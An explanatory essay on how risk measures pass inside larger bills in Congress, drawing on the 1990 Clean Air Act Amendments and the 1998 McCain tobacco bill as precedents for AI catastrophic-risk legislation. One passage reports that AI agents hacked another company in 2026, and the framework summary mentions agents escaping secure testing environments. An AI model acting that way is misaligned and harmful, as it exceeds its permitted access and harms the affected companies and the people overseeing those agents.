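# Risk-reduction measures passed inside broader packages: climate and public-health precedents for AI legislation

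## What does it mean to pass a risk-reduction measure inside a broader package?

In the United States Congress, measures against large or diffuse risks often become law inside bills about something else. For example, a spending bill may include a limit on a pollutant, and a bill about teenagers may include a rule on cigarettes. A package is a bill that combines several measures that members could have voted on separately. A measure's vehicle is the bill that carries it into law. Climate policy and public health offer several decades of American cases, including failures. These cases are newly useful because members of Congress have begun to write bills to guard against catastrophic harm from artificial intelligence, and the sponsors must decide whether to put such a measure to a vote by itself or combine it with others.

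### Why such measures struggle alone

The usual explanation starts with the economist Mancur Olson, who argued in the 1960s that large groups whose members each have a small stake organise badly. Members benefit whether or not they contribute to the campaign, so most do not contribute. Melnick, a political scientist at Boston College, describes how this applies to clean air. Every citizen gains a little, while the cost of regulation tends to fall heavily on a relatively small number of companies, which can afford lobbyists. In Wansley's (2015) summary of public choice theory, legislators want re-election, and interest groups can offer them votes and campaign money to win more.

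A measure against a diffuse risk concentrates its costs and spreads its benefits. Cowen and Tabarrok describe the reverse case in the American sugar quota. Millions of consumers each lose a little by the quota and have no reason to study it, while a handful of producers gain a great deal and study it closely. Cowen and Tabarrok's formula for political success is to diffuse the costs and concentrate the benefits.

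The delay between costs and benefits makes this worse. House members serve two-year terms and senators six-year terms, so if a rule's costs begin next year and its benefits arrive in 2050, its supporters must face the voters who bear those costs in several elections before they can point to any gain. Voters also rarely credit legislators for preventing a disaster.

Congress has still passed such laws. The political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted policies into four types by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few people or on many, and Stanford University's teaching table *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples* lists them. In client politics, a few people benefit and the costs fall on many, as with river and harbour works. In interest-group politics, one small group gains at the expense of another, and in majoritarian politics, both benefits and costs are spread widely. In entrepreneurial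 politics, many people benefit and the costs fall on a few. This type is named after the politician or campaigner who has to rouse a public that would not organise by itself. According to Contemporary Thinkers' page on Wilson's 1980 book *The Politics of Regulation*, he sent students to study government agencies because he thought the prominent economic theories of regulation were misguided, chiefly the "capture" theory that industries come to control their regulators.

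Packaging can move a measure from one type to another in Wilson's scheme. As Gustavsson (1980) points out in *Types of Policy and Types of Politics*, the scheme classifies policy changes by how each proposed change spreads costs and benefits. Adding compensation for the losers, or a benefit for a well-organised group, gives the change a different set of winners, even though the risk measure inside it stays the same. A Princeton University teaching chapter on interest groups is meant to show students how to "change the politics you have into the politics you want". Wansley contends that when powerful private groups oppose a regulation in the public interest, the best strategy is sometimes to fight fire with fire.

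An accident can also help a measure pass by raising its salience, the attention that voters and the press pay to it, but the bill still has to get through a long procedure. In the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI hacked another technology company, Hugging Face, and the alarm led members of both parties to propose a series of AI bills, which WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) lists. By then the House had one week left before its election break. Senators also went home without advancing a comprehensive AI package, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*.

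### How a bill becomes law

Any member of Congress can introduce a bill, but many bills go no further. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) describes the usual stages and warns that bills often skip or reorder them. In the House, the Speaker refers a bill to every committee with jurisdiction over part of it. In the Senate, a bill almost always goes only to the committee that handles its main subject. Committees receive far more bills than they can examine, so the chair chooses which ones get a hearing or a markup, the meeting at which members amend the text and vote on sending it to the full chamber. A sponsor who places a risk measure inside a bill on another subject therefore also chooses which chair decides whether to take it up.

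A majority can move quickly on the House floor. Party leaders either bring up a bill under "suspension of the rules", which allows no floor amendments and requires a two-thirds vote, or have the Rules Committee write special terms for it. House amendments must ordinarily be germane, meaning on the same subject as the bill, but the special terms can waive this requirement.

No Senate rule lets a simple majority end debate on a bill, so opponents can filibuster by prolonging debate or threatening to. Senators can end a filibuster through cloture, a vote to limit debate. Sixteen senators must sign the motion, the vote comes two days of session later, and three-fifths of the Senate, usually 60 of its 100 members, must agree. Debate can then continue for up to 30 more hours, after which the bill needs only a simple majority to pass. In practice, as Mesa (2026) puts it in *Chuck Schumer's Victory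 Preserves Democrats' Biggest Obstacle*, 41 senators can block a bill that most of their colleagues support. The one large exception is reconciliation, a budget procedure that lets the Senate pass tax and spending law by simple majority, though any senator can use the Byrd rule to challenge a provision as extraneous to the budget.

Until 1975, cloture required two-thirds of the senators voting, according to the U.S. Senate's history of the filibuster. The threshold may change again. *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster After Retaking the Senate?* (Greene, 2026) reports that Democrats will hold 56 seats from January 2027, their largest majority since 2009. Their senators disagree about changing the rule, but 51 of them could do it by setting a new precedent. Chuck Schumer, the incoming majority leader, promised only that discussions in his caucus would begin "very soon", according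 to The New Republic's *The Bar for Chuck Schumer Was Just Raised—by Chuck Schumer*. Unless Democrats change the rule, a contested AI bill outside reconciliation will need at least four Republican votes, and more if any Democrat defects.

The Senate's loose rules make it easier both to obstruct bills and to package measures together. Before cloture, amendments generally need not be germane, so a senator can offer a pollution limit as an amendment to a tax bill. After cloture, only germane amendments submitted in advance are in order.

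Both chambers must then agree to identical text. They can trade amendments until one side accepts, or appoint a conference committee, whose members from each chamber negotiate a single version. Each chamber votes on the resulting conference report as a whole and cannot amend it, so members cannot remove a provision the negotiators kept or restore one they dropped.

The President has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto the whole bill. Congress can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber but rarely does. Shutt and Figueroa report in *Schumer Defeats Van Hollen In Closed-Door Vote For US Senate Majority Leader* that Donald Trump said in November 2026 he expected to veto many of the next Congress's bills. A President has more to lose by vetoing a must-pass bill, one that Congress feels bound to enact by a deadline, such as annual spending or the defence authorization.

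An authorization gives an agency the legal authority to act, and a separate appropriation gives it funds. *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process* (Saturno, 2023) stresses that an authorization alone provides no money, so a statute can create a safety programme and leave it unfunded. Authorizations may be permanent or may expire on a set date, whereas Congress makes appropriations every year. Twelve annual acts fund the discretionary part of the budget, which is about one-third of federal spending according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Budget Process*.

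Congress has long tried to keep policy out of these spending acts. Saturno recounts that House members in 1835 blamed late appropriations on "debatable matters of another character" in the bills, and that from 1837 a House rule limited appropriations to purposes already authorized by law. The Senate adopted a similar rule in 1850. Congress can set these rules aside because the chambers made them and the Constitution doesn't require them. Year-end spending laws are now often omnibus bills, which are very large, combine many subjects, and include permanent policy alongside a single year's funding.

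### Four ways of joining measures

Some measures share a legal instrument. The same regulator, permit or reporting duty serves several purposes, and the drafter adds one more hazard to the list. The 1990 Clean Air Act Amendments put acid rain, city smog, toxic air pollutants and the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer under one statute and one agency, the Environmental Protection Agency. They also created an operating permit that put a plant's various duties in a single document.

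A side payment is a benefit that sponsors add to win over people who would lose from the measure or do not care about it. In 2004 the Senate tied federal regulation of cigarettes to a buyout for tobacco growers, which would pay them to give up their production quotas under an old federal programme. Both were in a tax bill, but the conference committee kept the buyout and dropped the regulation. Public-health groups did not get the regulation until a later Congress. A side payment need not be money. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe AI models and would also override state AI laws, which is known as preemption. Developers who dislike a patchwork of state rules might accept federal oversight in return for preemption.

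Sponsors can also gather measures under a common theme, usually one that few members want to vote against. The Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of 2009 mentions young people in its opening section and alludes to them in its title. But the law applies much more broadly, because it gave the Food and Drug Administration authority over tobacco products that adults buy too.

A measure may also pass as part of a must-pass bill on unrelated subjects. The American Innovation and Manufacturing Act directs a phase-down of hydrofluorocarbons, refrigerant gases that strongly warm the climate. It became law in December 2020 inside an omnibus that funded the government and provided pandemic relief.

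Real packages mix these forms. American manufacturers who expected to sell the substitutes backed the refrigerant measure, so its place in the omnibus does not by itself explain why it passed. One way to tell the forms apart is to imagine removing the risk measure from the bill. In a must-pass bill, the rest would be unchanged and only the measure's supporters would object. With a side payment, the recipients would gladly keep the payment without the obligation, which is roughly what happened in 2004. With a shared instrument, the measure is harder to remove because other provisions rely on the same permits and definitions. A shared theme gives the measure some protection as long as it plausibly fits that theme.

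### Three tests

Comparing cases requires asking the same questions of each, including whether the measure passed. A measure counts as passed only if it is enacted, so a bill that clears the House but stalls in the Senate has failed, however large the House majority.

Comparing the text a measure's sponsors first wanted with the text that became law shows what they cut or added to get it into the package. Cuts include weaker limits, later deadlines and exemptions for particular firms. Additions include side payments and preemption of state laws. Preemption can outweigh the measure's benefits if the state laws it displaces were stronger.

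One test is whether the measure lasted. A later Congress can repeal a provision, or leave it in law but refuse to fund it. Courts can strike it down or read it narrowly, and an agency can miss its deadlines. This test is harder for older laws to pass, because the presidency has changed hands six times since 1990 and only once since 2022.

### What counts as a catastrophic-risk provision for AI

A catastrophic-risk provision is a legal duty or power aimed at AI harms on the scale of mass casualties or loss of control. According to MeriTalk's summary, Senator Maria Cantwell's October 2026 framework lists the dangers of AI-enabled cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, loss of human control, and autonomous agents that escape secure testing environments. It also includes protections for children and workers. Those may be good policy, but they address other kinds of harm, so a package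 containing only them would have no catastrophic-risk provision.

Incident reporting is a clear example of a risk-reduction measure. Cantwell's proposal would require developers to tell the government when critical safeguards fail or when they lose control of an autonomous agent. Independent audits go further, since outside experts would check that a developer met federal safeguards before it released a covered model. The emergency suspension power in the FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026, goes further still. According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), the bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model on a written finding of "imminent catastrophic risk". The power would cover a company's internal use of the model as well as its release.

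These duties fall on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, which laws usually identify by a threshold of computing power. Representative Scott Franklin, a sponsor of the House bill, spoke of a "handful of companies" in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The duties burden a few firms and benefit everyone else, which closely matches Wilson's entrepreneurial politics. The fit is imperfect because several heads of those firms called for slower development in September 2026, while the President dismissed the danger as a "hoax", WLRN reports. The firms may still not support a particular duty once they see it in draft.

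### What a handful of cases can show

Comparing cases can show that a mechanism exists, but not how often it operates. The tobacco buyout proves that a conference committee can pay the losers and drop the measure the payment was for. Estimating a success rate would require a count of all the risk measures that sponsors tried to package, including those that leaders rejected in private and that left no public record. The well-known climate and health cases are not a sample from such a list.

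A simple comparison with stand-alone bills would not settle much either. Sponsors may choose a package because a measure is too weak to pass alone, which would make packaging look worse than it is. Party leaders may also admit only measures that already have broad support, which would make it look better. Outcomes also depend on the size of majorities, the President and the state of the economy, and a small set of cases is not enough to control for these. If the Senate lowers its cloture threshold in 2027, bills that failed for lack of a sixtieth vote will also be a poorer guide to what an AI bill needs.

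## How did the 1990 Clean Air Act Amendments win large majorities in both parties?

The 1990 Clean Air Act Amendments easily cleared the Senate's sixty-vote threshold. The House approved the final text by 401 to 25 on 26 October 1990, and the Senate followed by 89 to 10 the next day, according to the chronology the Environmental Protection Agency issued when President George H. W. Bush signed the law (EPA 1990). But Congress had not made a major revision to the Clean Air Act in thirteen years, and bills against acid rain, one of the 1990 law's main targets, had failed throughout the 1980s.

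### A decade of deadlock

Acid rain forms when sulphur dioxide, mostly from coal-fired power plants, turns to acid in the atmosphere. It can fall hundreds of miles downwind, and the strongest complaints came from New England and Canada. Members of Congress from the Northeast and the West proposed bills to cut emissions by 6 to 12 million tons a year. A few Midwestern states would have paid most of the cost, so some bills spread the cost through a national electricity tax, which the Northeast and West opposed.

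Three men held up acid-rain controls in the 1980s, according to *The Political Economy of Market-Based Environmental Policy* (Joskow and Schmalensee, 1998). President Ronald Reagan opposed environmental regulation generally. Robert Byrd, the Democratic leader in the Senate, represented West Virginia, which mined and burned high-sulphur coal. John Dingell of Michigan, who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee from 1981, was mainly concerned about cars. He expected any bill that opened up the Clean Air Act to tighten tailpipe standards as well, so he blocked them all. The prospect of a broader package therefore delayed acid-rain controls for years, although they eventually became law as part of one.

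In 1989 George Bush, who had promised to be "the Environmental President", succeeded Reagan, and George Mitchell of Maine, a keen supporter of acid-rain controls, succeeded Byrd as Senate majority leader. The share of Americans who agreed that environmental standards could not be too high and that improvement must continue whatever the cost had risen from 45 percent in 1981 to 80 percent in 1989. The coal lobby also represented fewer workers, as employment in eastern mines fell from about 202,000 to 115,000 over the decade.

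### The bargains of 1989 and 1990

Bush announced his proposal on 12 June 1989. It covered acid rain, toxic air pollutants and city smog, and it borrowed the idea of tradable pollution permits from the Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group. Dingell himself introduced the bill in the House, with 146 cosponsors.

Dingell still disagreed over cars with Henry Waxman of Los Angeles, who chaired the health subcommittee. Waxman wanted two rounds of tailpipe cuts. The first would have reduced hydrocarbons by 39 percent and nitrogen oxides by 60 percent by 1993, and the second would have halved what was left by 2000. His own subcommittee rejected the plan on 26 September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Rejects Waxman Plan on Emissions* (1989). By the end of the month, he and Dingell had agreed to apply California's planned standards to cars nationwide. They then settled their differences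 on smog and air toxics in private, and the full committee approved the bill by 42 to 1. The final law made a second round of tailpipe cuts conditional on an EPA study of whether the country needed one by model year 2004. The EPA concluded that it did and adopted the stricter limits in February 2000, according to the Congressional Research Service's *EPA's Tier 2 Emission Standards for New Motor Vehicles*.

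The bill met more difficulty in the Senate. The environment committee approved it by 15 to 1 in November 1989, but in January Bush threatened to veto it because of its cost. Mitchell pulled the bill from the floor on 1 February and began a month of closed-door talks between senators and administration officials. Any senator could attend, and states with a large stake in acid rain made sure they were represented.

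Mitchell and the Republican leader, Bob Dole, then defended the compromise against amendments from both environmentalists and business allies, but some narrow provisions still got in. Garrett and Winner (1992), in *Legislative History of the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990*, count 111 amendments on the Senate floor, including one allowing a Tennessee plant to burn rubbish for steam and one exempting farmers' ammonia tanks. The Senate passed the bill by 89 to 11 in April, and the House passed its own version by 401 to 21 in May.

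The conference committee, which had nine senators and 138 House members, finished its work in October. The administration had estimated that the Senate's version would cost $20 billion a year, on top of the $33 billion the country was already spending, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Senate Passes Clean Air Act Amendments* (1990). Bush had originally proposed a $20 billion ceiling. He signed the final bill even though it exceeded that ceiling by at least a quarter, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Negotiators Complete Clean Air Bill* (1990).

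### Smog, toxics and the ozone layer

To reduce smog, the law tightened tailpipe standards, required cleaner petrol in the smoggiest cities, and set new deadlines for cities that missed air-quality standards.

The air-toxics title listed 189 hazardous pollutants. Large sources first had to match the best pollution controls in use at similar plants. The EPA would then assess the remaining cancer risk to the most exposed person. Negotiators expected these rules to cut factories' toxic emissions by as much as 90 percent over twenty years.

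The ozone title was the part of the law nearest to a global catastrophic risk. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and related chemicals destroy the layer of ozone that shields life from ultraviolet radiation, and the damage reaches every country, no matter who emits them. Bush's bill did not mention these chemicals. The Senate's ozone provisions came from a separate bill that John Chafee, a Rhode Island Republican, introduced in March 1989, and the House's came from an amendment that Dingell offered on the floor the day the bill passed. The law phased out CFCs by 2000.

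This title would probably have become law in some form without the package. The United States had already joined the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that limits these chemicals. The EPA's *Overview* of the amendments notes that both chambers roughly followed the schedule in the revised treaty. The title's supporters also gave up little to pass it. The concessions that Garrett and Winner list include exemptions for Alaskan oil production and aviation safety from the phase-out of halons, which are gases used to fight fires. Senators also removed $75 million for encouraging other countries to join the treaty.

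The package may have mattered more for speed, and for domestic rules on recycling, disposal and substitutes that went beyond the treaty's production limits. The Senate committee absorbed Chafee's bill only eight months after it was introduced, so nobody can know whether it would have stalled on its own. Congress waited until the 2020 omnibus to deal with the hydrofluorocarbons that replaced many of these chemicals.

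### How the allowance market works

To reduce acid rain, Congress capped power plants' total sulphur dioxide emissions and let the plants decide among themselves which would make the cuts. From 2000, the cap was about 9 million tons a year, roughly half the 1980 level. The government issued allowances, each letting its holder emit one ton in a given year or any later one, and gave nearly all of them to the plants for free.

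A generating unit's basic allocation of allowances was its average fuel use in 1985–87 multiplied by a permitted emission rate. For the dirtiest units, which had to comply from 1995, the rate was 2.5 pounds of sulphur dioxide per million British thermal units (Btu) of heat. From 2000 the scheme covered almost every fossil-fuel plant, and the rate fell to 1.2 pounds, or the unit's own 1985 rate if that was lower. A dirty unit that burned 50 trillion Btu of coal a year would receive 62,500 allowances a year from 1995 and 30,000 a year from 2000.

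Monitors recorded each plant's emissions continuously. The owner had thirty days after the end of the year to hand over one allowance for every ton emitted. An owner who fell short paid a fine of $2,000 for each uncovered ton and had to make further cuts later. Owners could sell or save spare allowances.

Suppose two plants each emit 10,000 tons and receive 5,000 allowances. Plant A can cut up to 8,000 tons at $200 a ton by switching to low-sulphur coal. Plant B needs a scrubber, which removes sulphur from the flue gas at $600 a ton. Without trading, each plant must cut 5,000 tons. With trading, A cuts 8,000 tons and sells its 3,000 spare allowances to B at, say, $400 each.

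| | Cost without trading | Tons cut with trading | Cost of those cuts | Allowance trade | Net cost with trading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant A | $1.0 million | 8,000 | $1.6 million | receives $1.2 million | $0.4 million |
| Plant B | $3.0 million | 2,000 | $1.2 million | pays $1.2 million | $2.4 million |
| Both | $4.0 million | 10,000 | $2.8 million | none | $2.8 million |

The two plants emit 10,000 tons between them in either case, and any price between $200 and $600 leaves both owners better off.

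Now suppose Congress takes 1,000 allowances from plant A and gives them to plant B. Plant A still cuts 8,000 tons, because its cuts are still the cheapest, but it has only 2,000 allowances to sell. Emissions and the total cost of cutting them stay the same, but plant A's owner is $400,000 poorer and plant B's is $400,000 richer. *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* (Schmalensee and Stavins, 2012) concludes that, unless trading itself is costly, Congress can distribute allowances to win support without weakening the cap.

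### Who received extra allowances

The allowances were expected to be worth about $5 billion a year, so members of Congress bargained over them. Philip Sharp of Indiana, who chaired the House energy subcommittee, first asked for other regions to share the Midwest's costs, but his colleagues rejected each cost-sharing formula as a tax. The negotiators agreed to reallocate allowances instead, according to the Los Angeles Times' *House Panel OKs Stiff Clean Air Bill* (1990). House leaders used free allowances in a similar way in their 2009 climate bill.

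Joskow and Schmalensee used EPA data on 3,842 generating units to trace where the extra allowances went. Schmalensee had helped prepare Bush's proposal and had taken part in the talks with senators. Power plants in Illinois, Indiana and Ohio received a combined 200,000 extra allowances a year in the first phase. Another 3.5 million, over five years, went to utilities that installed scrubbers rather than switching fuel, which preserved a market for high-sulphur coal.

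The rules that took effect in 2000 filled eight dense pages. Quentin Burdick, who chaired the Senate environment committee, obtained special treatment for five units in his state, North Dakota. Another provision applied only to small, old units belonging to a utility of a certain size with fewer than 78,000 customers. Only two units qualified, both in Springfield, Missouri.

The negotiators protected the cap with a clause known as the ratchet, which scaled almost all the later allocations down to a fixed total, so a favour for one utility reduced the others' shares. The ratchet eventually cut allocations by 9.6 percent, when most participants had expected less than 5. But some favours did allow more pollution. The senators had won additional emissions cuts by starting each phase a year early, and the bonuses offset those cuts over several years.

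Most coal states did not gain from the second-phase allocation of allowances, which suggests that the allowances did not buy off the law's main opponents. Joskow and Schmalensee compared the final allocation with the average of three plausible alternatives. West Virginia received 18 percent fewer allowances than that average and Pennsylvania 14 percent fewer, while New York received 28 percent more and California about three times as many.

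The coal states may have preferred compensation in other forms, such as early allowances, scrubber subsidies and aid for miners. They were also outnumbered. Congress never voted on the allocation, so Joskow and Schmalensee simulated votes, assuming that members would back whichever rule gave their state more allowances and ignoring differences under 5 percent. An equal percentage cut for every state, the rule most favorable to high-emission states, lost the simulated Senate vote 68 to 20 to a rule aimed at dirty plants. The extra allowances seem to have served more to keep the winners united than to compensate the losers.

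### Byrd's amendment for coal miners

Byrd's amendment offered up to three years of unemployment and retraining benefits to the 3,000 to 5,000 coal miners likely to lose their jobs, and more limited help to other workers, at a cost of $500 million. Mitchell and Dole had offered a cheaper plan for a wider range of workers, according to the Bangor Daily News. The White House promised to veto any bill that contained Byrd's amendment.

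The Senate rejected the amendment by 50 to 49 on 29 March 1990. Los Angeles Times' *Senate Kills Obstacle to Clean Air Bill Passage* (1990) reports that Joseph Biden switched sides during the roll call after Bush's chief of staff guaranteed him by telephone that the President would veto the bill. It also reports that bad weather delayed the flight of Senator J. Bennett Johnston of Louisiana, whose vote might have changed the result.

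Two Republicans voted with Byrd against their own leaders, even though their states had no high-sulphur miners and both unions and conservationists rated them poorly. Joskow and Schmalensee think the most plausible explanation is that they hoped to provoke the veto. Opponents of a bill can sometimes defeat it by supporting a side payment that is too generous for the bill to survive.

A smaller fund, for displaced workers in any industry, survived. The House voted 274 to 146 for the amendment creating it, offered by Bob Wise, also of West Virginia, according to Voteview's *Key Vote 101st Congress > House > Vote 490*. The amendment authorized $250 million over five years. On the last night of the conference, negotiators narrowed the eligibility rules to remove another veto threat. The government had spent less than $29 million of the money by May 1995.

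### Results against forecasts

Schmalensee and Stavins report that power plants' sulphur dioxide emissions fell from 15.9 million tons in 1990 to 10.2 million in 2004, even though coal-fired generation grew by a quarter. Nearly every plant complied, and emissions reached the long-term target in 2007 and fell to 5.1 million tons by 2010.

The cuts also cost less than expected. A consultancy's 1990 forecast implied that removing the last ton needed to meet the cap would cost $572. Allowances sold for $273 at the EPA's 2004 auction, after prices had begun to rise. Estimates of the savings over conventional regulation range from 15 to 90 percent.

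About a third of the early emission cuts came from cheaper rail transport of low-sulphur coal rather than from emissions trading. Congress had deregulated the railways by 1980, and the price of hauling this coal from Wyoming and Montana to the Midwest fell by more than half between 1979 and 1993.

In 1990, analysts predicted benefits about equal to costs. Later studies put the benefits at $59 billion to $116 billion a year, against costs of $0.5 billion to $2 billion. Lakes and forests recovered much more slowly than the law's supporters had hoped. More than 95 percent of the benefit comes from people breathing fewer fine sulphate particles, a danger that researchers documented mostly after the law passed. How far regulators should count such health co-benefits was later disputed.

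### Why the package passed

Presidential sponsorship best fits the timing. Bills failed under Reagan, who opposed them, and one passed within two years of George H. W. Bush, who proposed his own, taking office. But Mitchell replaced Byrd as Senate majority leader at almost the same time, so the two effects are hard to separate. Dingell also still chaired his House committee despite Bush's sponsorship, and the bill moved because he and Waxman agreed on car standards, the issue that had led him to block earlier bills.

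Low polarisation explains the size of the majorities better than it explains why Congress finally passed a bill. In the Senate vote of April 1990, 87 percent of Republicans and 91 percent of Democrats supported the bill. But environmental votes had divided Congress by region rather than party since the 1970s, and the acid-rain bills of the 1980s still failed. Regional divisions persisted in the April 1990 vote, when five of the eleven senators who voted no were Democrats from West Virginia, Illinois and Ohio, including Byrd.

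Once a bill was advancing, negotiators could use divisible side payments to bargain. Such payments had always been possible in principle, but an earlier attempt to compensate the Midwest, through an electricity tax, had drawn as much opposition as support. Emission allowances could provide compensation without requiring members to vote for a tax.

Visible harm helped put clean air on the agenda. More than a hundred cities had unhealthy air, and Canada complained loudly about acid rain. Detailed evidence mattered less. A federal programme spent about $600 million studying acid rain, but Joskow and Schmalensee found no visible effect on the 1990 debates. Fine particles turned out to do the most damage, but they played little part in the argument.

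### The law since 1990

The emissions cap outlasted the allowance market. Congress had written the cap into the statute and gave the EPA no power to tighten it as evidence about fine particles accumulated. President George W. Bush asked Congress for a lower cap, but his bill died in committee in 2005. The EPA then tried to achieve the same result by regulation, and allowance prices rose above $1,200 in anticipation.

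In July 2008 a federal appeals court struck down the regulation. The Clean Air Act requires each state to stop its pollution from harming its neighbours, and unlimited trading between states could not guarantee that. The price of an allowance fell from $315 to $115 in a day. The EPA's replacement rule restricted trading across state lines, and by the 2012 auction an allowance cost 56 cents. The Supreme Court upheld the replacement in 2014.

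The acid-rain title is still law in 2026, though other rules now limit sulphur dioxide more than it does. The air-toxics title has become more contentious. A clause in it lets a President exempt plants for up to two years if the technology to comply is unavailable and national security requires the exemption. In April 2025 President Trump used that clause to exempt dozens of coal-fired plants from tighter limits on mercury and other toxic metals.

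## Why did the 1998 McCain tobacco bill collapse?

Eight years after the Clean Air Act Amendments, the Senate took up another large public-health package, a tobacco bill by John McCain, an Arizona Republican. Most senators supported this one too, but on 17 June 1998 the motion to end debate got 57 of the 60 votes it needed. The bill never came to a vote on its merits.

### The June 1997 settlement

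By 1997 about 40 states were suing cigarette makers to recover the cost of treating sick smokers. On 20 June the states' attorneys general and the companies announced a settlement. The Christian Science Monitor's *Defeat of Tobacco Bill* recounts that the companies would pay $369 billion over 25 years and curb their advertising in return for immunity from most lawsuits. They also accepted some regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

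The attorneys general could drop their own states' suits, but they could not settle the claims of people they did not represent. The Los Angeles Times article *Tobacco Wars Now Shifting to Courtroom* (1998) counts about 800 suits by individual smokers, 15 class actions, more than 30 suits by union health funds, and others by Blue Cross and Blue Shield insurance plans in 38 states. Most of these plaintiffs relied on state law, which only a federal statute could override. The companies also needed an antitrust exemption before they could safely agree on how to market cigarettes. A federal appeals court was considering whether the FDA had power over nicotine, and Congress could make that case irrelevant by granting the agency that power.

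The agreement lost momentum while it waited for Congress. President Bill Clinton delayed for much of the summer and then did not endorse it. Minnesota's lawsuit brought out damaging company documents, which encouraged those who wanted tougher terms. According to *Tobacco Bill's Defeat Leaves K-12 Plans Uncertain* (Hoff, 1998), Clinton also proposed spending tobacco money on other programmes, including $12 billion for smaller school classes. The White House later gave up the class-size money to get the bill to the Senate floor.

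### What McCain's committee wrote

Trent Lott, the Republican majority leader, asked McCain to move a bill through the Commerce Committee, which approved it almost unanimously. The bill, S. 1415, aimed to raise at least $516 billion over 25 years, 40 percent more than the settlement. Much of this would come from a charge that would rise to $1.10 a pack over five years, according to Oncology News International's *Senate Fails to Bring McCain Tobacco Control Bill to a Vote* (1998). Tobacco companies would also pay heavy penalties if teenage smoking did not fall fast enough.

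The bill would have given the FDA power to approve new tobacco products, order recalls and reduce or eliminate nicotine. It would also have paid tobacco farmers for lost production quotas and compensated owners of cigarette vending machines. It included rules on insurance coverage for breast-cancer surgery as well, according to the summary in Voteview's *105th Congress > Senate > Vote 459* (1998).

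Instead of immunity, the bill offered the companies a yearly ceiling on the damages they would have to pay. Voteview's summary puts the ceiling at $6.5 billion, while The Christian Science Monitor puts it at $8 billion. To qualify, a company had to sign an agreement limiting its advertising, and it would lose the protection if it challenged the bill's advertising limits in court. This condition mattered because the government can defend limits on speech more easily when a company has accepted them than when the government imposes them.

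The tobacco companies said the bill would bankrupt them and withdrew their support. They then spent $40 million or $50 million, depending on the account, on an advertising campaign to persuade the public that the bill was a huge tax increase. The insurance industry had spent about $10 million on its "Harry and Louise" advertisements against Clinton's 1993 health plan. McCain complained that callers to talk shows were repeating the tobacco companies' advertisements.

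### The amendments

The Senate debated the bill for almost 80 hours over four weeks. Its first major change removed the companies' legal protection. Senate Democrats' *Senate Roll Call Vote #00051* records that senators had already voted 79 to 19 that spring for a non-binding statement against immunity. Judd Gregg, the New Hampshire Republican who wrote that statement, then joined Patrick Leahy, a Vermont Democrat, in an amendment on the companies' liability. On 21 May the Senate rejected a motion to kill the amendment by tabling it, and by 17 June the ceiling on damages had gone. The change satisfied senators who objected to shielding cigarette makers. The companies had already withdrawn their support for the bill, and the change removed their main reason to return.

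Senators from both parties also wanted tougher penalties for missing the youth-smoking targets. In early June, 28 Republicans and 38 Democrats voted against killing an amendment on the subject, according to ProPublica's *Senate Vote 149*.

Republicans wanted some of the tobacco money for the fight against illegal drugs. On 9 June the Senate voted 52 to 46 for an amendment by Paul Coverdell of Georgia. The amendment, worth $9.74 billion according to Vote Smart's *Illegal Drug Amendment*, would have paid for more policing of drug smuggling, restricted student aid for people with drug convictions and banned federal needle exchanges. A Democratic alternative failed. Public-health groups objected to losing money for work against teenage smoking. On 11 June the White House budget office tried to repair the amendment, drafting wording to "reinstate the floors" and let the drug programmes draw on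 general revenue, as Gotbaum (1998) told Clinton's adviser Elena Kagan in *Draft Language Requested on Coverdell Tobacco Amendment*.

The next addition was a tax cut proposed by Phil Gramm, a Texas Republican. To offset the marriage penalty, the extra income tax some couples paid because they were married, it gave couples who earned less than $50,000 a $3,300 deduction, phased in by 2008. It also let self-employed people deduct the full cost of their health insurance. Gramm presented the plan as a rebate for the low-income smokers who would pay most of the $1.10-a-pack price increase. He estimated that it would return a third of the bill's revenue to taxpayers.

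Democrats tried to table Gramm's tax-cut amendment on 10 June and lost by 48 to 50. ProPublica's *Senate Vote 154* shows that 49 Republicans and one Democrat voted to keep it. A coalition including the American Cancer Society warned that the tax cut "could wipe out funding" for the bill's health programmes, according to the Associated Press's *The GOP Amendment* (1998). The White House had tacitly accepted the tax cut.

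The Senate took longer to agree on limits to lawyers' fees. The private lawyers who had worked on the states' suits stood to earn very large sums, which Republicans wanted to cap. The Senate tabled two attempts by Lauch Faircloth of North Carolina before adopting a version by Slade Gorton of Washington on 16 June. Clinton accepted the limits, although they hurt the lawyers. In *Remarks on Senate Action on Tobacco Legislation and an Exchange With Reporters*, Clinton (1998) listed the fee limits, the tax cut and the drug money as evidence of his side's flexibility.

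### Did the additions win votes?

The Senate held four cloture votes in nine days, with a major amendment adopted between each vote and the next.

| Vote | Added since the previous vote | For–against | Democrats for | Republicans for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | | 42–56 | 42 | 0 |
| 10 June | Anti-drug programmes | 43–55 | 43 | 0 |
| 11 June | Marriage tax cut | 43–56 | 43 | 0 |
| 17 June | Limits on lawyers' fees | 57–42 | 43 | 14 |

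The drug money and the tax cut had not won over any more Republicans by 11 June. The one extra vote on 10 June came from a Democrat who had missed the first vote. On 11 June, even McCain voted against ending debate on his own bill, according to the U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 105th Congress* (1998).

McCain's vote is a reason not to read too much into the early roll calls. Sixteen Democrats and no Republicans signed the first cloture motion (Congressional Record, 1998). Republicans who wanted to offer more amendments had a reason to keep the debate going whatever they thought of the bill. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, which supported the bill, said on 9 June that the vote concerned "partisan procedural issues" rather than tobacco control. Lott himself called the vote on 17 June. The fee limits were new by then, but the Republican leadership had also become willing to hold the vote,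 so the 14 Republicans who voted yes may have supported the bill all along.

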